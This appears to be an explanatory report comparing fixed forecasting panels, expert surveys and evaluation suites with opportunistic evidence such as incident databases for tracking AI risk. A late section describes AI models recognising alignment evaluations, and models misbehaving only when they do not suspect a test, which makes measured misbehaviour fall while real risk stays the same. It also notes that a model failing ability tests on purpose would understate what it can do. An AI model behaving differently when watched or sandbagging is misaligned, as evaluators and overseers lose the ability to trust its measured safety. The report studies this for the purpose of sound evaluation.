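# Fixed question panels and opportunistic evidence for tracking AI risk

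## Fixed instruments and opportunistic evidence

Tracking AI risk means repeatedly estimating how large or how near the dangers from artificial intelligence are, and judging whether they are growing. Governments, research institutes and AI companies use two kinds of source. Fixed instruments, such as panels of forecasters, recurring surveys and sets of tests for AI models, repeat the same questions or tasks at planned times. Opportunistic evidence is whatever happens to surface, such as news stories, entries in incident databases, newly published tests and company announcements. With either kind, an estimate can change because the world changed or because the method of measurement did, and the two kinds differ a good deal in how easily an analyst can tell which.

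### Risk indicators and the risk itself

A risk indicator is a measurable quantity that analysts take as a sign of how large or how near an AI risk is. The risk itself, meaning how probable a harm is and how bad it would be, mostly cannot be measured because it concerns events that have not happened yet. For example, at least four quite different indicators are relevant to AI-enabled cybercrime, the use of AI to defraud people or break into their computers.

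One is the total losses that the US Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI) publishes each year from public complaints to its Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3). The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) puts losses for 2025 at $20.877 billion, 26% more than the year before, from just over a million complaints. The 22,364 complaints that mention AI account for $893 million, about 4% of the losses. The true share is probably higher. Investment frauds with a reported AI connection cost victims $632 million, while investment fraud as a whole cost more than $8 billion. The FBI concludes from this gap that many victims do not realise how far AI may be involved. The AI figure therefore includes only losses that victims recognised as involving AI and chose to report. The loss total also leaves out some of the costs of cybercrime. GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, a critical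 survey of 27 estimates, includes the costs of responding to attacks and preventing them as well as the sums stolen or extorted.

Another indicator comes from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), which asked experts in mid-2026 what losses the FBI would report in later years. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert expects $46 billion for 2031 if AI progresses slowly and $70 billion if it progresses rapidly. These forecasts measure expert opinion about a future loss statistic, which is itself an indirect measure of the risk.

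Capability tests measure what AI models can do rather than the crimes committed with them. Cybench, for instance, gives models "capture-the-flag" exercises, in which they have to retrieve a specific piece of data from a server. A high score suggests that a model could help an attacker, but doesn't show whether any attacker is using it. By contrast, a news report about a family tricked by a cloned voice establishes that such frauds occur, and often how they work, but not how many there are.

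### What each kind of source holds constant

A fixed instrument repeats the same questions or tasks with the same people or models at planned times, under the same rules and scoring. A capability test can't keep the same models, because its purpose is to detect how models change. Its owner can instead keep the same rule for choosing them, such as testing every major release from a named list of companies.

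Forecasts are scored using resolution criteria, the written rules for settling a question. LEAP respondents had forecast when the US, the UK or the EU would restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute ruled that this did not count because the models had already been released. A looser reading would have settled the question at once, and forecasts made before and after that change would have been answers to different questions.

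This discipline makes readings comparable, meaning that a difference between two of them reflects a change in the world and not in the instrument, the sample or the scoring. Comparability is easily lost. The FBI's report appears every year, but the FBI did not record the AI label in 2023 or 2024, so there is no earlier figure to compare with the $893 million and no trend yet.

An opportunistic stream is a source whose content and timing depend on what happens and on who reports it. It is useful to know who decides what enters such a stream, and when. Journalists and their editors decide this for news, and companies decide it for their own disclosures. The advantage of an opportunistic stream is coverage, the share of important risks that a source can capture at all. For example, a journalist can write about a type of fraud that no survey designer had thought of.

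Fixed instruments and opportunistic evidence are easiest to tell apart in a quiet month. A fixed instrument still yields a reading, and even an unchanged forecast is informative. An incident database may have no new entries because nothing went wrong or because nobody was looking for incidents.

### The main fixed instruments

LEAP is the most ambitious standing panel on AI. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts who answer monthly surveys. They are 76 computer scientists, 76 people from industry, 68 economists and 119 people who work on AI policy. The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs the panel, says it also surveys 1,400 members of the public and 60 "superforecasters", people with an outstanding record in earlier forecasting tournaments. It launched LEAP in June 2025 and planned at the end of that year to continue for three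 more years.

LEAP surveys roughly the same panel each month, but each round, or wave, has a different theme and most of the questions change. No question from the first wave was repeated until the eighth, in April and May 2026, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). The 264 experts and superforecasters who answered the same question in both waves form a matched panel. LEAP is therefore a fixed instrument for the questions it repeats, but the rest of it is, so far, a series of well-run single surveys.

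Surveys of AI researchers are larger and rarer. The best known go to people who published in leading AI venues during the previous year, so the pool of respondents changes from one survey to the next even when the wording stays the same. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, report that the median forecast for when machines will outperform humans at every task moved 13 years earlier between two such surveys held a year apart.

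Evaluation suites are collections of tasks with set scoring rules, which their owners run on one model after another. Independent organisations such as METR and Apollo Research run them, as do government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute. METR's best-known result is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, at which a model is predicted to succeed with a given probability, usually 50%. Sarma and colleagues note that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, meaning that models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer distinguishes between them.

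### The main opportunistic streams

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of harms and near harms in which an AI system played a part. Contributors submit a source, typically a news article, and editors either attach it to an existing incident or open a new one, so ten articles about one fraud count as ten reports but one incident. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) sets the test for inclusion as whether the harm would probably have occurred in much the same way without the AI. It counts as a near harm a case in which a bank employee stops a victim who is about to send money to a voice-cloning fraudster. The same case would add nothing to the FBI's loss total. The database records publicly documented allegations and does not adjudicate every factual claim in them.

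The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, automates most of the same job. The OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* describes a process that starts with Event Registry, a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into events. The monitor takes the events tagged with AI concepts, around 1,000 a day. A small language model removes those that look irrelevant, and a larger one sorts the rest into incidents, where AI led to actual harm, and hazards, where it plausibly could. The models then classify the individual articles as a check, and the monitor uses the most common label. The OECD gives the daily number of resulting items as around 10 in one passage and 30 in another, and it does not independently verify the stories. This procedure dates from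 November 2024. A different classifier produced the older entries, and the OECD is relabelling them to make the series consistent, which shows that even an opportunistic stream can keep some of its rules fixed.

Research groups build new benchmarks when they have an idea and the money. These benchmarks often test something that no existing suite covers, but they have no earlier results to compare with.

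Company disclosures include test scores, accounts of misuse and decisions about release. Companies choose what to disclose and when, and outsiders can misjudge those choices. Many forecasters expected AI companies to keep quiet about high Cybench scores in 2025 for fear of scrutiny. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* says they probably did badly on that benchmark partly because they overestimated this reluctance. Disclosures also affect the forecasts that fixed panels collect. When Anthropic voluntarily withheld its Mythos model, some LEAP panellists took the decision as evidence that AI had reached a dangerous level of capability, and so forecast earlier government restrictions.

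### Mixed cases

Many sources are only partly fixed. Cybench has a fixed set of 40 tasks and a fixed scoring method. In 2025, when the best model on its leaderboard had solved 22.5% of the tasks, participants in the forecasting exercise *UK Ransomware forecasts* predicted whether any model would reach 30% by August, which required solving three more tasks. Several pointed out that nobody seemed to update the leaderboard regularly. If a suite's owner tests only the models they have time for, the results can still be used to compare any two tested models, but not to determine when models improved, because a flat stretch on the leaderboard may mean that models stopped improving or that testing stopped.

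Irregular timing can disturb other instruments too. On 8 May 2026, METR added a preview of Mythos to its results, which raised the longest task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time from an hour and a half to 3 hours 6 minutes. LEAP was then asking its panellists to forecast that number, in a survey that closed three days later, so some panellists may have seen the new result before answering while others had not.

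The reverse case is a fixed question that anyone may answer. In January 2025, the public forecasting site Metaculus opened one on the running example, asking whether generative AI would help to cause a major cyberattack before the end of the year. The wording and deadline were set in advance. The displayed forecast was 19%, based on three forecasters. If the site simply averaged their answers, a fourth person who put the chance at 60% would raise the figure to 29%, even though none of the original three had changed their mind. Such a question has fixed wording but an opportunistic set of respondents, so a change in the headline number means little unless the site also shows how earlier respondents have changed their forecasts.

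The FBI's statistic also has both fixed and opportunistic parts. Its categories and annual schedule are mostly stable, but victims decide whether to complain. The centre received a few thousand complaints a month in its early days and now averages almost 3,000 a day. The rise reflects both more crime and a greater readiness to report it. So each part of a source has to be classified separately, and the part that matters is the one a given comparison relies on.

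### The precedent in public health

Epidemiologists have used the same division for decades. The World Health Organization (WHO) gives the standard definitions in *Early detection, assessment and response to acute public health events* (2014). Indicator-based surveillance is the regular collection and analysis of structured data from well-identified, mostly health-based sources. Event-based surveillance is the organised collection of mainly unstructured, ad hoc information about health events or risks, including press reports and rumours. In *Event-based Surveillance*, an explainer by the CDC, the US public health agency, a hospital laboratory's routine reports of confirmed influenza cases are an example of indicator-based surveillance. A teacher who tells a local health official that unusually many pupils are absent with similar symptoms is taking part in event-based surveillance.

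Health agencies collect event reports as well as routine indicator-based data because the routine data have known weaknesses. The WHO observes that they are often late or incomplete and cover a limited list of known risks, so they can miss a new pathogen. *Use of Unstructured Event-Based Reports for Global Infectious Disease Surveillance* lists fear of damage to trade and tourism, and clearance through several layers of government, among the reasons official reports are delayed. In Europe, most routine reporting has run on annual cycles, which Zucs, Beauté and colleagues (2024), in *Focus, vigilance, resilience*, judge too slow for catching outbreaks that cross borders. They assign event reports to detecting and assessing threats, and only indicator-based data to measuring disease burden and long-term trends.

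Even routine counts may not be comparable. During the COVID-19 pandemic, countries changed their testing policies so often, and so differently, that case numbers became hard to compare over time. Zucs and colleagues describe a remedy called sentinel surveillance, in which a defined sample of patients at chosen clinics and hospitals takes the same tests whatever the general policy. A matched panel is based on the same idea.

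The parallel with AI is limited. Both kinds of disease surveillance track illness, whereas most fixed instruments for AI record capabilities or opinions and very few record harm. The FBI's loss figures come closest to a routine case count. Verification also differs, since the WHO calls a report a "signal" until someone has checked it, and only then an "event". By that standard, many entries in the AI incident databases are still signals.

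The two kinds of source also differ in how much work it takes to gather their data. Murphy and colleagues report that experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each of LEAP's early surveys. At that rate, each wave takes roughly 250 hours of specialists' time if all 339 respond. The OECD's monitor uses reporting that newsrooms have already paid for.

| | Fixed instrument | Opportunistic stream |
|---|---|---|
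| Comparability | High while question, respondents, scoring and timing stay the same | Low, because reporters, rules and public interest all shift |
| Coverage | Only the risks its designers thought to include | Any harm that someone notices and makes public, including new kinds |
| Speed | Waits for the next round: a month for a new LEAP wave, a year for the FBI's losses | Often days: the OECD monitor processes events one to four days old |
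| Cost | High per reading: recruiting experts, building tasks, running models | Low per item, with sorting and checking as the main expense |
| Typical error | A precise answer to a question that no longer matters | Taking more reporting for more harm |

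## When answers from different years can be compared

Every survey result reflects both people's opinions and how the survey measured them. When researchers repeat a survey, some effects of the method stay the same and cancel out when the results are compared, but others change and can easily be mistaken for a change of opinion.

### The parts of a reading

An analyst can write the reading that a survey gives at time *t* as a sum of four terms:

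$$R_t = V_t + I_t + S_t + e_t$$

V is the true value. In an opinion survey, this is the average view of the whole population the survey represents, such as everyone who publishes at leading AI conferences. I is the instrument effect, the shift caused by the wording and order of the questions, the answer format and the method of combining answers. S is the sample effect, the systematic difference between the kind of people who respond and the population as a whole. The last term, e, is noise, which comes from chance in which individuals replied and from people answering slightly differently on different days.

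Subtracting one reading from a later one gives

$$R_2 - R_1 = (V_2 - V_1) + (I_2 - I_1) + (S_2 - S_1) + (e_2 - e_1)$$

Two readings are comparable when the instrument effect and the sample effect are each the same in both, and the noise is small compared with the difference between the readings. Neither effect has to be zero. A bathroom scale that reads two kilograms too high still measures a weight gain correctly. Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys of AI researchers may over-represent people who are optimistic about the field's potential. That would bias every date such a survey produces, but not the change in that date between surveys, as long as the over-representation stayed the same.

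An analyst can't tell from two headline numbers how much each term contributed, so each term needs extra evidence. Giving two wordings to random halves of a sample measures an instrument effect, comparing subgroups of respondents helps to measure a sample effect, and asking the same people again after a short interval measures part of the noise. Even if all these checks succeed, V is still an opinion, so a perfect comparison can establish that researchers changed their minds about when human-level AI will arrive, but not that it came any closer.

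### The AI Impacts surveys

The best-known repeated survey of AI researchers was run by AI Impacts, a research group, in 2016, summer 2022 and October 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports the results of the two later rounds. The main question is about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when unaided machines can "accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A second question, given to different respondents, is about the "full automation of labor", when machines could do the same for every occupation.

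Half of the respondents, chosen at random, estimated how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone, such as high-level machine intelligence, to reach 10%, 50% and 90%. The other half estimated the chance of reaching it within three set periods, such as 10, 20 and 40 years. The researchers fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, averaged the curves, and found the year in which the average reached 50%. For the task question, that year was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey, the 13-year change that many later articles quote.

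| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publication venues | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Answers to the task question | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
| Year with a 10% chance, all tasks | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| Year with a 50% chance, all tasks | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| Answers to the occupation question | 97 | 202 | 774 |
| Year with a 50% chance, all occupations | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

AI Impacts kept almost all the questions identical across the three rounds. In 2016, the task question mistakenly asked about 40 years ahead, while the other questions used 50. AI Impacts repeated the mistake in the later rounds so that the answers would stay comparable.

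### What could explain the 13 years

The sample changed much more than the questions. In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to a random half of the people who had published the year before at NeurIPS or ICML, two large machine-learning conferences, and 738 responded. In 2023 it wrote to every author it could reach from six venues, adding three conferences and a journal, and 2,778 responded. If researchers at the new venues expected human-level AI sooner, the forecast date would have moved earlier even if no one had changed their mind.

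Grace and colleagues could check how much the new venues affected the results because 58% of the 2023 respondents had published at one of the two original venues. On the task question, this group's 50% date differed from the other respondents' by only about three months. The combined date must lie between the two groups' dates, so the new venues can explain at most about three months of the 13-year change. On the occupation question, the two groups differed by 6.3 years, which is still small compared with the 48-year change.

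Chance is also an unlikely explanation. Grace and colleagues tested the answers of respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities. After they discarded the most extreme answers, the average time until a 50% chance had fallen by 12.5 years (confidence interval 7.6 to 17.4). A little over one of those years passed between the surveys, but the rest of the fall is far more than noise would produce.

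A change in who chose to respond is harder to rule out. The response rate was 17% in 2022 and 15% in 2023, but ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters about AI safety came out between the surveys, so the second may have appealed to different people. AI Impacts compared respondents with non-respondents only in 2023, when it found, for example, that people working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents. In the same year, respondents who had taken their first degree in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence 11 years earlier than the rest, one of the larger gaps between groups. This suggests that even if the 2022 sample had included none of these people and the 2023 sample had consisted entirely of them, the expected date would have moved by less than 13 years.

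The questionnaire also changed slightly. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) lists changes to the order and flow of the questions, as well as some new questions. Nobody tested how these changes affected answers to the task question. The effect would have to be unusually large to matter much, but the same survey shows that large effects occur.

### Two framings of nearly the same question

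In 2023 the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but it didn't reach 50% for every occupation until 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so machines that can do every task can presumably do every occupation too. The gap between the two dates exceeded 60 years in all three rounds, and Grace and colleagues don't know why. They point out that only the task question told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and that the occupation question followed several others about particular jobs, such as truck driver and surgeon. Thinking about surgeons first may make full automation seem further away.

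The answer format also affects the forecasts. In 2023, respondents who gave years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 17 years away, while those who gave probabilities put it 34 years away. If AI Impacts had used only one format in 2022 and only the other in 2023, the switch alone could have moved the date by more than 13 years. It used both formats in the same proportions each year, so the effect of format should largely cancel out.

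The effect of the task and occupation wordings seems to cancel when an analyst compares proportional changes in the forecasts, but not when the analyst compares changes in years. If each wording simply added a fixed number of years, both forecast dates would have moved by the same amount between 2022 and 2023, but the task date moved by 13 years and the occupation date by 48. Measured from the time of each survey, however, the task forecast fell from 37 years to 24 and the occupation forecast from 142 years to 93, both falls of about 35%. The wording thus seems to have acted more like a multiplier. This pattern may be partly luck, since the two dates moved in opposite directions between 2016 and 2022, though the 2016 figure for occupations is based on only 97 answers.

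Separate random groups answered the two questions, and both expected full automation much sooner than their predecessors had, so the 13-year shift is unlikely to have come from a quirk of the task question. The best explanation is that researchers changed their minds during the fourteen months that included ChatGPT's launch, though differences in who responded and the new question order may also have contributed.

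It is less clear what the researchers changed their minds about. The survey also asked when AI would be able to do particular things, such as folding laundry or writing a bestselling novel. For the 32 tasks that appeared in both years, the expected date moved only one year earlier on average, and for 11 of them it moved later. Most of these tasks were expected in less than ten years, so their dates had less room to move, but the change looks smaller than for the task question even as a proportion of the expected wait. Researchers seem to have revised their estimates of the time between such milestones and full automation more than their estimates of when the milestones will be reached.

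### Risk estimates and later rounds

The same surveys include a more direct risk indicator, the probability that high-level machine intelligence will have an "extremely bad" long-run outcome, such as human extinction. The median answer was 5% in all three rounds, but the mean fell from 14% in 2022 to 9% in 2023, and the share of respondents who gave at least 10% fell from 48% to 38%. People tend to answer such questions in round numbers, so the median can stay at 5% while many answers around it change. The fall in the mean is less certain than the 13-year move, because only 559 of the 738 respondents answered this question in 2022, against 2,704 of 2,778 in 2023. The views of the missing respondents, about a quarter of the 2022 sample, may have differed.

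The method of combining answers can also change the headline result. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data by pooling the task and occupation answers and taking the median of the individual curves instead of their mean. This moved the 50% date from 2047 to 2073. The choice is about presentation, and Adamczewski is unsure that the median is an improvement, but AI Impacts planned to use the new code for future rounds. Comparing a new result from that code with the old 2047 date could therefore show a shift of decades even if respondents' answers had not changed. Running the old answers through the new code would avoid this problem, and is possible because the code and data are public.

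AI Impacts ran the survey again in 2024, according to *FAQ* (Grace, 2025), a post about the survey's methods. The post, from October 2025, says the results are "coming soon". Three months earlier, Grace had written that they should be out soon, in reply to AlexChalk (2025), who was looking for more recent figures in *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* Until AI Impacts publishes them, the series ends in 2023, so it can't show how researchers have reacted to the three years of rapid progress since.

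*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In the 2023 AI Impacts survey, 35% preferred slower progress. Concern may well have risen, but these two figures can't show a sharp rise because the questions differed. Respondents in 2023 were asked which rate of progress would make them most optimistic for humanity's future, and "stopping" was not one of the possible answers.

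### LEAP's repeated question

LEAP removes most of the sample problem by surveying the same people each time. In summer 2025 its members forecast how much AI would affect society by 2040, and they answered the same question again in April and May 2026. They used the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by impact. Level 7 is a "technology of the decade", such as credit cards, level 8 a "technology of the century", such as electricity, and level 9 a "technology of the millennium", such as agriculture. Level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans.

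Each respondent spreads 100% of probability over the levels, which gives an expected level. Someone who puts 50% on level 7 and 50% on level 8 has an expected level of 7.5. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, the Forecasting Research Institute found that the experts' mean expected level rose by 0.20, from 7.86 to 8.06, and the superforecasters' by 0.39, from 7.50 to 7.89. The mean would rise by 0.20 if everyone moved 20 percentage points of probability up one level. The public's mean rose by only 0.07.

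Answers from different years are easier to compare when the question names a fixed year. LEAP's question was about 2040 both times, so a respondent with nothing new to consider had no reason to change their answer. In the AI Impacts surveys, a question about the next 20 years refers to a different calendar year each time, as Adamczewski notes, so a respondent who repeats the same percentage has in effect moved their forecast later.

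Many respondents still changed their forecasts considerably. Of the 264 people, 74% stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, 15% (about 40) raised it by more than one level, and 11% (about 29) lowered it by more than one. The mean shift is small because the increases and decreases mostly cancel out. If the changes followed a bell curve, the 15% and 11% figures would imply a standard deviation of roughly 0.9 of a level, more than four times the experts' average shift.

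The average is still informative, because averaging over many people reduces noise. The Forecasting Research Institute's post gives no margins of error, but they can be estimated roughly. LEAP has about 60 superforecasters, so at least 204 of the 264 must be experts. With a standard deviation of 0.9, the standard error of the experts' mean shift is at most 0.9/√204, or about 0.06. The observed shift of 0.20 is more than three times that. For the superforecasters, the standard error is about 0.12 or a little more, and their shift of 0.39 is also roughly three times as large. Both groups therefore probably did move upwards. But the calculation assumes that people's errors are independent. If an impressive AI model came out in the week of the survey and briefly raised everyone's expectations, averaging would not remove the effect.

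### Testing for noise in the answers

Some of the 69 or so people who moved by more than a level had presumably learned something that changed their view. Others may have held the same view throughout and expressed it differently, since few people have a settled opinion on whether AI will resemble electricity or agriculture. The two readings alone can't tell these groups apart. If each answer consists of a belief plus independent noise with variance σ², then

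variance of observed changes = variance of real changes + 2σ²

The noise counts twice because it affects both answers. To measure it, the Forecasting Research Institute could ask a random part of the panel the same question again after two or three weeks. By then, most people would have forgotten their exact numbers, but few would have changed their minds unless major news had arrived in between. The variance of the changes in their answers would then estimate 2σ².

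Suppose the short-term changes had a standard deviation of 0.8, compared with 0.9 over nine months. The variance of the real changes would be 0.81 − 0.64 = 0.17, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.4. Most of the apparent change of opinion would then be noise. If the short-term figure were 0.3, nearly all of the change would be real. The Institute has reported no such retest for this question.

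Until it does, stories about the individuals whose answers changed most deserve caution. A person whose first answer was unusually high or low by accident will tend to give a less extreme one the next time. The answers of the most extreme respondents of 2025 would therefore tend to move towards the middle in 2026 even if no belief had changed.

### Attrition and panel conditioning

Attrition, the loss of people from a panel, can produce a trend even if nobody changes their answer. Suppose 300 people answer a question with a mean of 7.8, and the 60 most sceptical, whose mean is 7.2, then leave. If the other 240 give the same answers again, the mean rises to 7.95. That increase of 0.15 is three-quarters of the shift that LEAP found among experts.

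Comparing only the respondents who answered both times, known as a matched panel, prevents this, because the same 240 people would show a shift of zero. But the result then describes only those who stayed. LEAP has about 400 experts and superforecasters, so the 264 are about two-thirds of them. Turnout had been higher in the second wave, when 277 experts and 58 superforecasters answered, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025). If the missing third had lost interest because they thought AI was overhyped, the matched panel would overstate the upward movement. Researchers can check for this bias by comparing the first answers of those who stayed and those who left. Similar answers would make serious bias less likely, though those who left could still have changed their views afterwards.

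Matching also creates a problem, because answering questions can change how people answer later ones. Survey researchers call this panel conditioning. LEAP's early surveys typically took 44 minutes, so at that pace somebody who completed eight would have spent almost six hours thinking about AI's future. They might read more about AI as a result, or learn to avoid extreme forecasts. This effect is stronger in the eighth survey than in the first, so subtracting the first survey's answers from the eighth's doesn't remove it.

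The public's mean forecast hardly moved, which is weak evidence against the idea that repeated questioning pushes everyone's forecasts up. But experts may respond to repeated questioning differently. A proper test would recruit new experts in the same way as the old ones and ask them the question for the first time in the same month as the existing panel. Any systematic difference between the two groups would then be due to conditioning or to the kind of people who stay in a panel.

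The AI Impacts surveys have less of this problem because they draw a new sample each time. But Grace notes that some people presumably remember taking an earlier survey, and the invitations contained links to past results. A respondent who followed a link might have anchored on the old dates, which would make the change between rounds look smaller than it was. Drawing new samples also risks a change in who answers, whereas the risk with a standing panel is that the same people change how they answer. A monitoring programme that can afford it would use a standing panel and add some new members each round.

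### The dispute over "rapid progress"

Small changes in how a question is asked can have very large effects on the answers. Bouchard (2025), in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel"*, cites an earlier survey by the Institute in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5% when respondents answered in percentages, but 1 in 15 million when they answered in odds after seeing examples of rare events such as death by lightning. Grace and colleagues add that these respondents were members of the public, and AI researchers may be less susceptible. LEAP had a subtler problem, which was that the published description of a question did not match the question.

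LEAP's first wave described three scenarios for AI at the end of 2030, called slow, moderate and rapid progress. In the rapid scenario, AI writes novels worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, outcompetes any human software engineer and independently develops cures for cancer. Experts forecast what percentage of LEAP panellists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for the progress that had occurred. *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's launch post for the panel, at first reported the average forecast for the rapid scenario, 23%, as the probability that the scenario would happen.

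Bouchard compared this to an election. A forecast that a candidate will receive 55% of the vote doesn't mean that the candidate has a 55% chance of winning, which might be 80% or 90%. titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, worked out how far apart the numbers could be. Take an expert who believes that rapid progress has a 23% chance. The expert expects about 85% of panellists to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it if it doesn't. The share they should expect on average is

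0.23 × 85% + 0.77 × 20% ≈ 35%

The best answer also depends on the scoring rule. LEAP penalises the square of the error, so the best answer is the average, 35%. If it penalised the size of the error rather than its square, the best answer would be 20%, the share in the more probable case. An expert whose probability is 23% could therefore properly answer 35% or 20%, depending on the rule, and a reader who took either answer as the expert's probability would be wrong.

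Respondents also probably did not all answer the question as written. The scenarios were three and a half pages long and did not repeat the question at the end, and one superforecaster admitted misreading it. titotal concludes that nobody can be sure which question the published average applies to.

The Institute's researchers defended the design but accepted that they had described the result wrongly. They argued that people may disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true, and that a panel vote gives a definite result for scoring forecasts. Ezra Karger of the Institute added that asking about the panel separates a stubborn respondent's own view from their forecast of what their peers will think. He also argued that the error did not greatly affect the results, because several pieces of evidence supported each of the report's five main findings. By 2 December 2025 the Institute had corrected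 both the report and the launch post to say that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panellists to choose the rapid scenario.

The correction left the number unchanged but changed which other figures it can be compared with. A probability of rapid progress from another survey, or from a later LEAP wave with a more direct question, measures something else. Even a repeat with the same wording might not be comparable, because panellists who followed the dispute would probably read the question more carefully. The vote could also be affected by attrition, since its result will depend on who is still on the panel in 2030.

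titotal suggests asking directly for the probability of each scenario and adding separate questions about the panel's vote, which could still be scored. To keep a link with the first wave, the Institute could give the old question to a random half of the panel and the new one to the other half, once, and measure the difference between them. AI Impacts did this in 2023 when it wanted to add an example, research on bias in AI models, to its definition of AI safety research. Half of the 1,329 respondents received the new definition and half the old one, and their answers were practically the same. The extra example therefore can't explain why 70% of respondents in 2023 wanted society to give safety research a higher priority, compared with 49% in 2016.

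## How evaluation suites wear out and are replaced

A forecasting question about 2040 can stay in use unchanged until 2040, but a test for AI models wears out sooner. It can rank models only while some of its tasks are still too hard for them, and other faults can make its results unreliable even before models can do every task. Its owner can then keep the test and learn less from each new result, or change it and make new results less comparable with old ones.

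### Causes of wear

Saturation is the easiest cause to see. Suppose a test has 100 equally hard tasks, and a new model has three times the old model's odds of solving each one. If the old model scored 50%, the new one should score about 75%, a gap five times the typical chance error in a score. If the old model scored 95%, the new one should score about 98%. The gap is then about 3 points and the typical chance error about 2, so the same improvement is hard to distinguish from chance.

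Faulty tasks matter more as scores rise, because they make up a larger share of the remaining failures. If 40 of a test's 500 tasks have scoring programs that reject correct answers, a perfect model would score 92%. The faulty tasks would account for 40 of the 250 failures of a model that scores 50%, but 40 of the 50 failures of a model that scores 90%.

Something like this happened to SWE-bench Verified, for a time the coding benchmark that AI companies quoted most. It consists of 500 real problems from public software projects, and a model's solution is marked by running the project's own tests. In February 2026 OpenAI announced that it would stop reporting the score. It had audited problems that models often failed and found that the tests for more than half of them rejected working solutions. It also found that leading models could reproduce some of the original human fixes, presumably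 because the fixes were in their training data. The tests can also be too lenient. METR (2026) found that the projects' maintainers would reject many solutions that pass.

Leaked answers raise a score without any gain in skill. An evaluator can look for them by comparing results on public and private tasks. METR bases its time horizons on 228 software tasks, 34 of them public. In March 2026, METR's Alexander Barry recalculated the horizons without the public tasks. Most models' 50% time horizons changed by only 5 to 10%, but that of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell by 40%, from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Four public tasks in machine-learning research account for almost the whole drop. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on any of the public tasks, and these four resemble other optimisation problems at which Opus 4.6 is unusually good. Barry suspects that the drop reflects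 the large effect a few tasks can have on a result, rather than leaked answers.

A developer can also train a model on tasks that resemble those in the test. The model then gets better at such tasks, but its score becomes a poorer guide to how it does on other work. A critic in the comments at Transformer, an AI publication, argues that the leading companies train hard for the very benchmarks that METR has used to check its trend in other fields, so the benchmarks' agreement with the trend proves little. Outsiders can't easily test this charge, because companies disclose little about their training data. Companies could also produce a milder form of this effect without intending to. Reinforcement learning, in which a model practises and receives rewards for success, works best on tasks where a program can check the answer, and automatically scored tests consist of such tasks.

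### Models that recognise a test

Some tests measure what a model tends to do, such as whether it would deceive its users, rather than what it can do. METR calls these propensity evaluations. They depend on the model behaving in the test as it would elsewhere, which becomes doubtful once the model can distinguish tests from other situations.

By late 2026, models commonly recognised when they were being evaluated. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in nearly every case that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Anthropic found that the model voiced this suspicion more often than its other recent models, and said this makes behaviour in real use harder to predict. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6.2 Astra, the safety document published with the model,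 also describes more signs that the model recognised evaluations.

A model that considers this possibility doesn't necessarily act on it, but if it does, comparisons over time could be very misleading. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of runs when it doesn't suspect a test, and never when it does. If it suspects a test in 20% of runs, the measured rate of misbehaviour is 0.8 × 10% = 8%. If a later model with the same tendencies suspects a test in 95% of runs, the measured rate is 0.05 × 10% = 0.5%. The measured rate has fallen sixteenfold even though the later model is no safer in ordinary use.

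An evaluator can compare the runs in which the model said it suspected a test with the runs in which it did not. But if it voices suspicion in 95% of 200 runs, only ten remain in the second group, and the model may have recognised the test in some of those without saying so. Tests of ability are less vulnerable to this problem, because a model would have to fail on purpose to distort the result, and its score would then understate what it can do.

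### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's time horizon is worth studying in detail because it is widely quoted, it has worn out quickly, and its repairs are well documented.

METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It pays professionals, with about five years' relevant experience on average, to attempt the task, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no usable times, an expert estimates the length. AI models then attempt each task several times, usually six to eight, and a program marks each attempt as a success or failure. For each model, METR fits the curve

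$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\beta(\ln h - \ln t)}}$$

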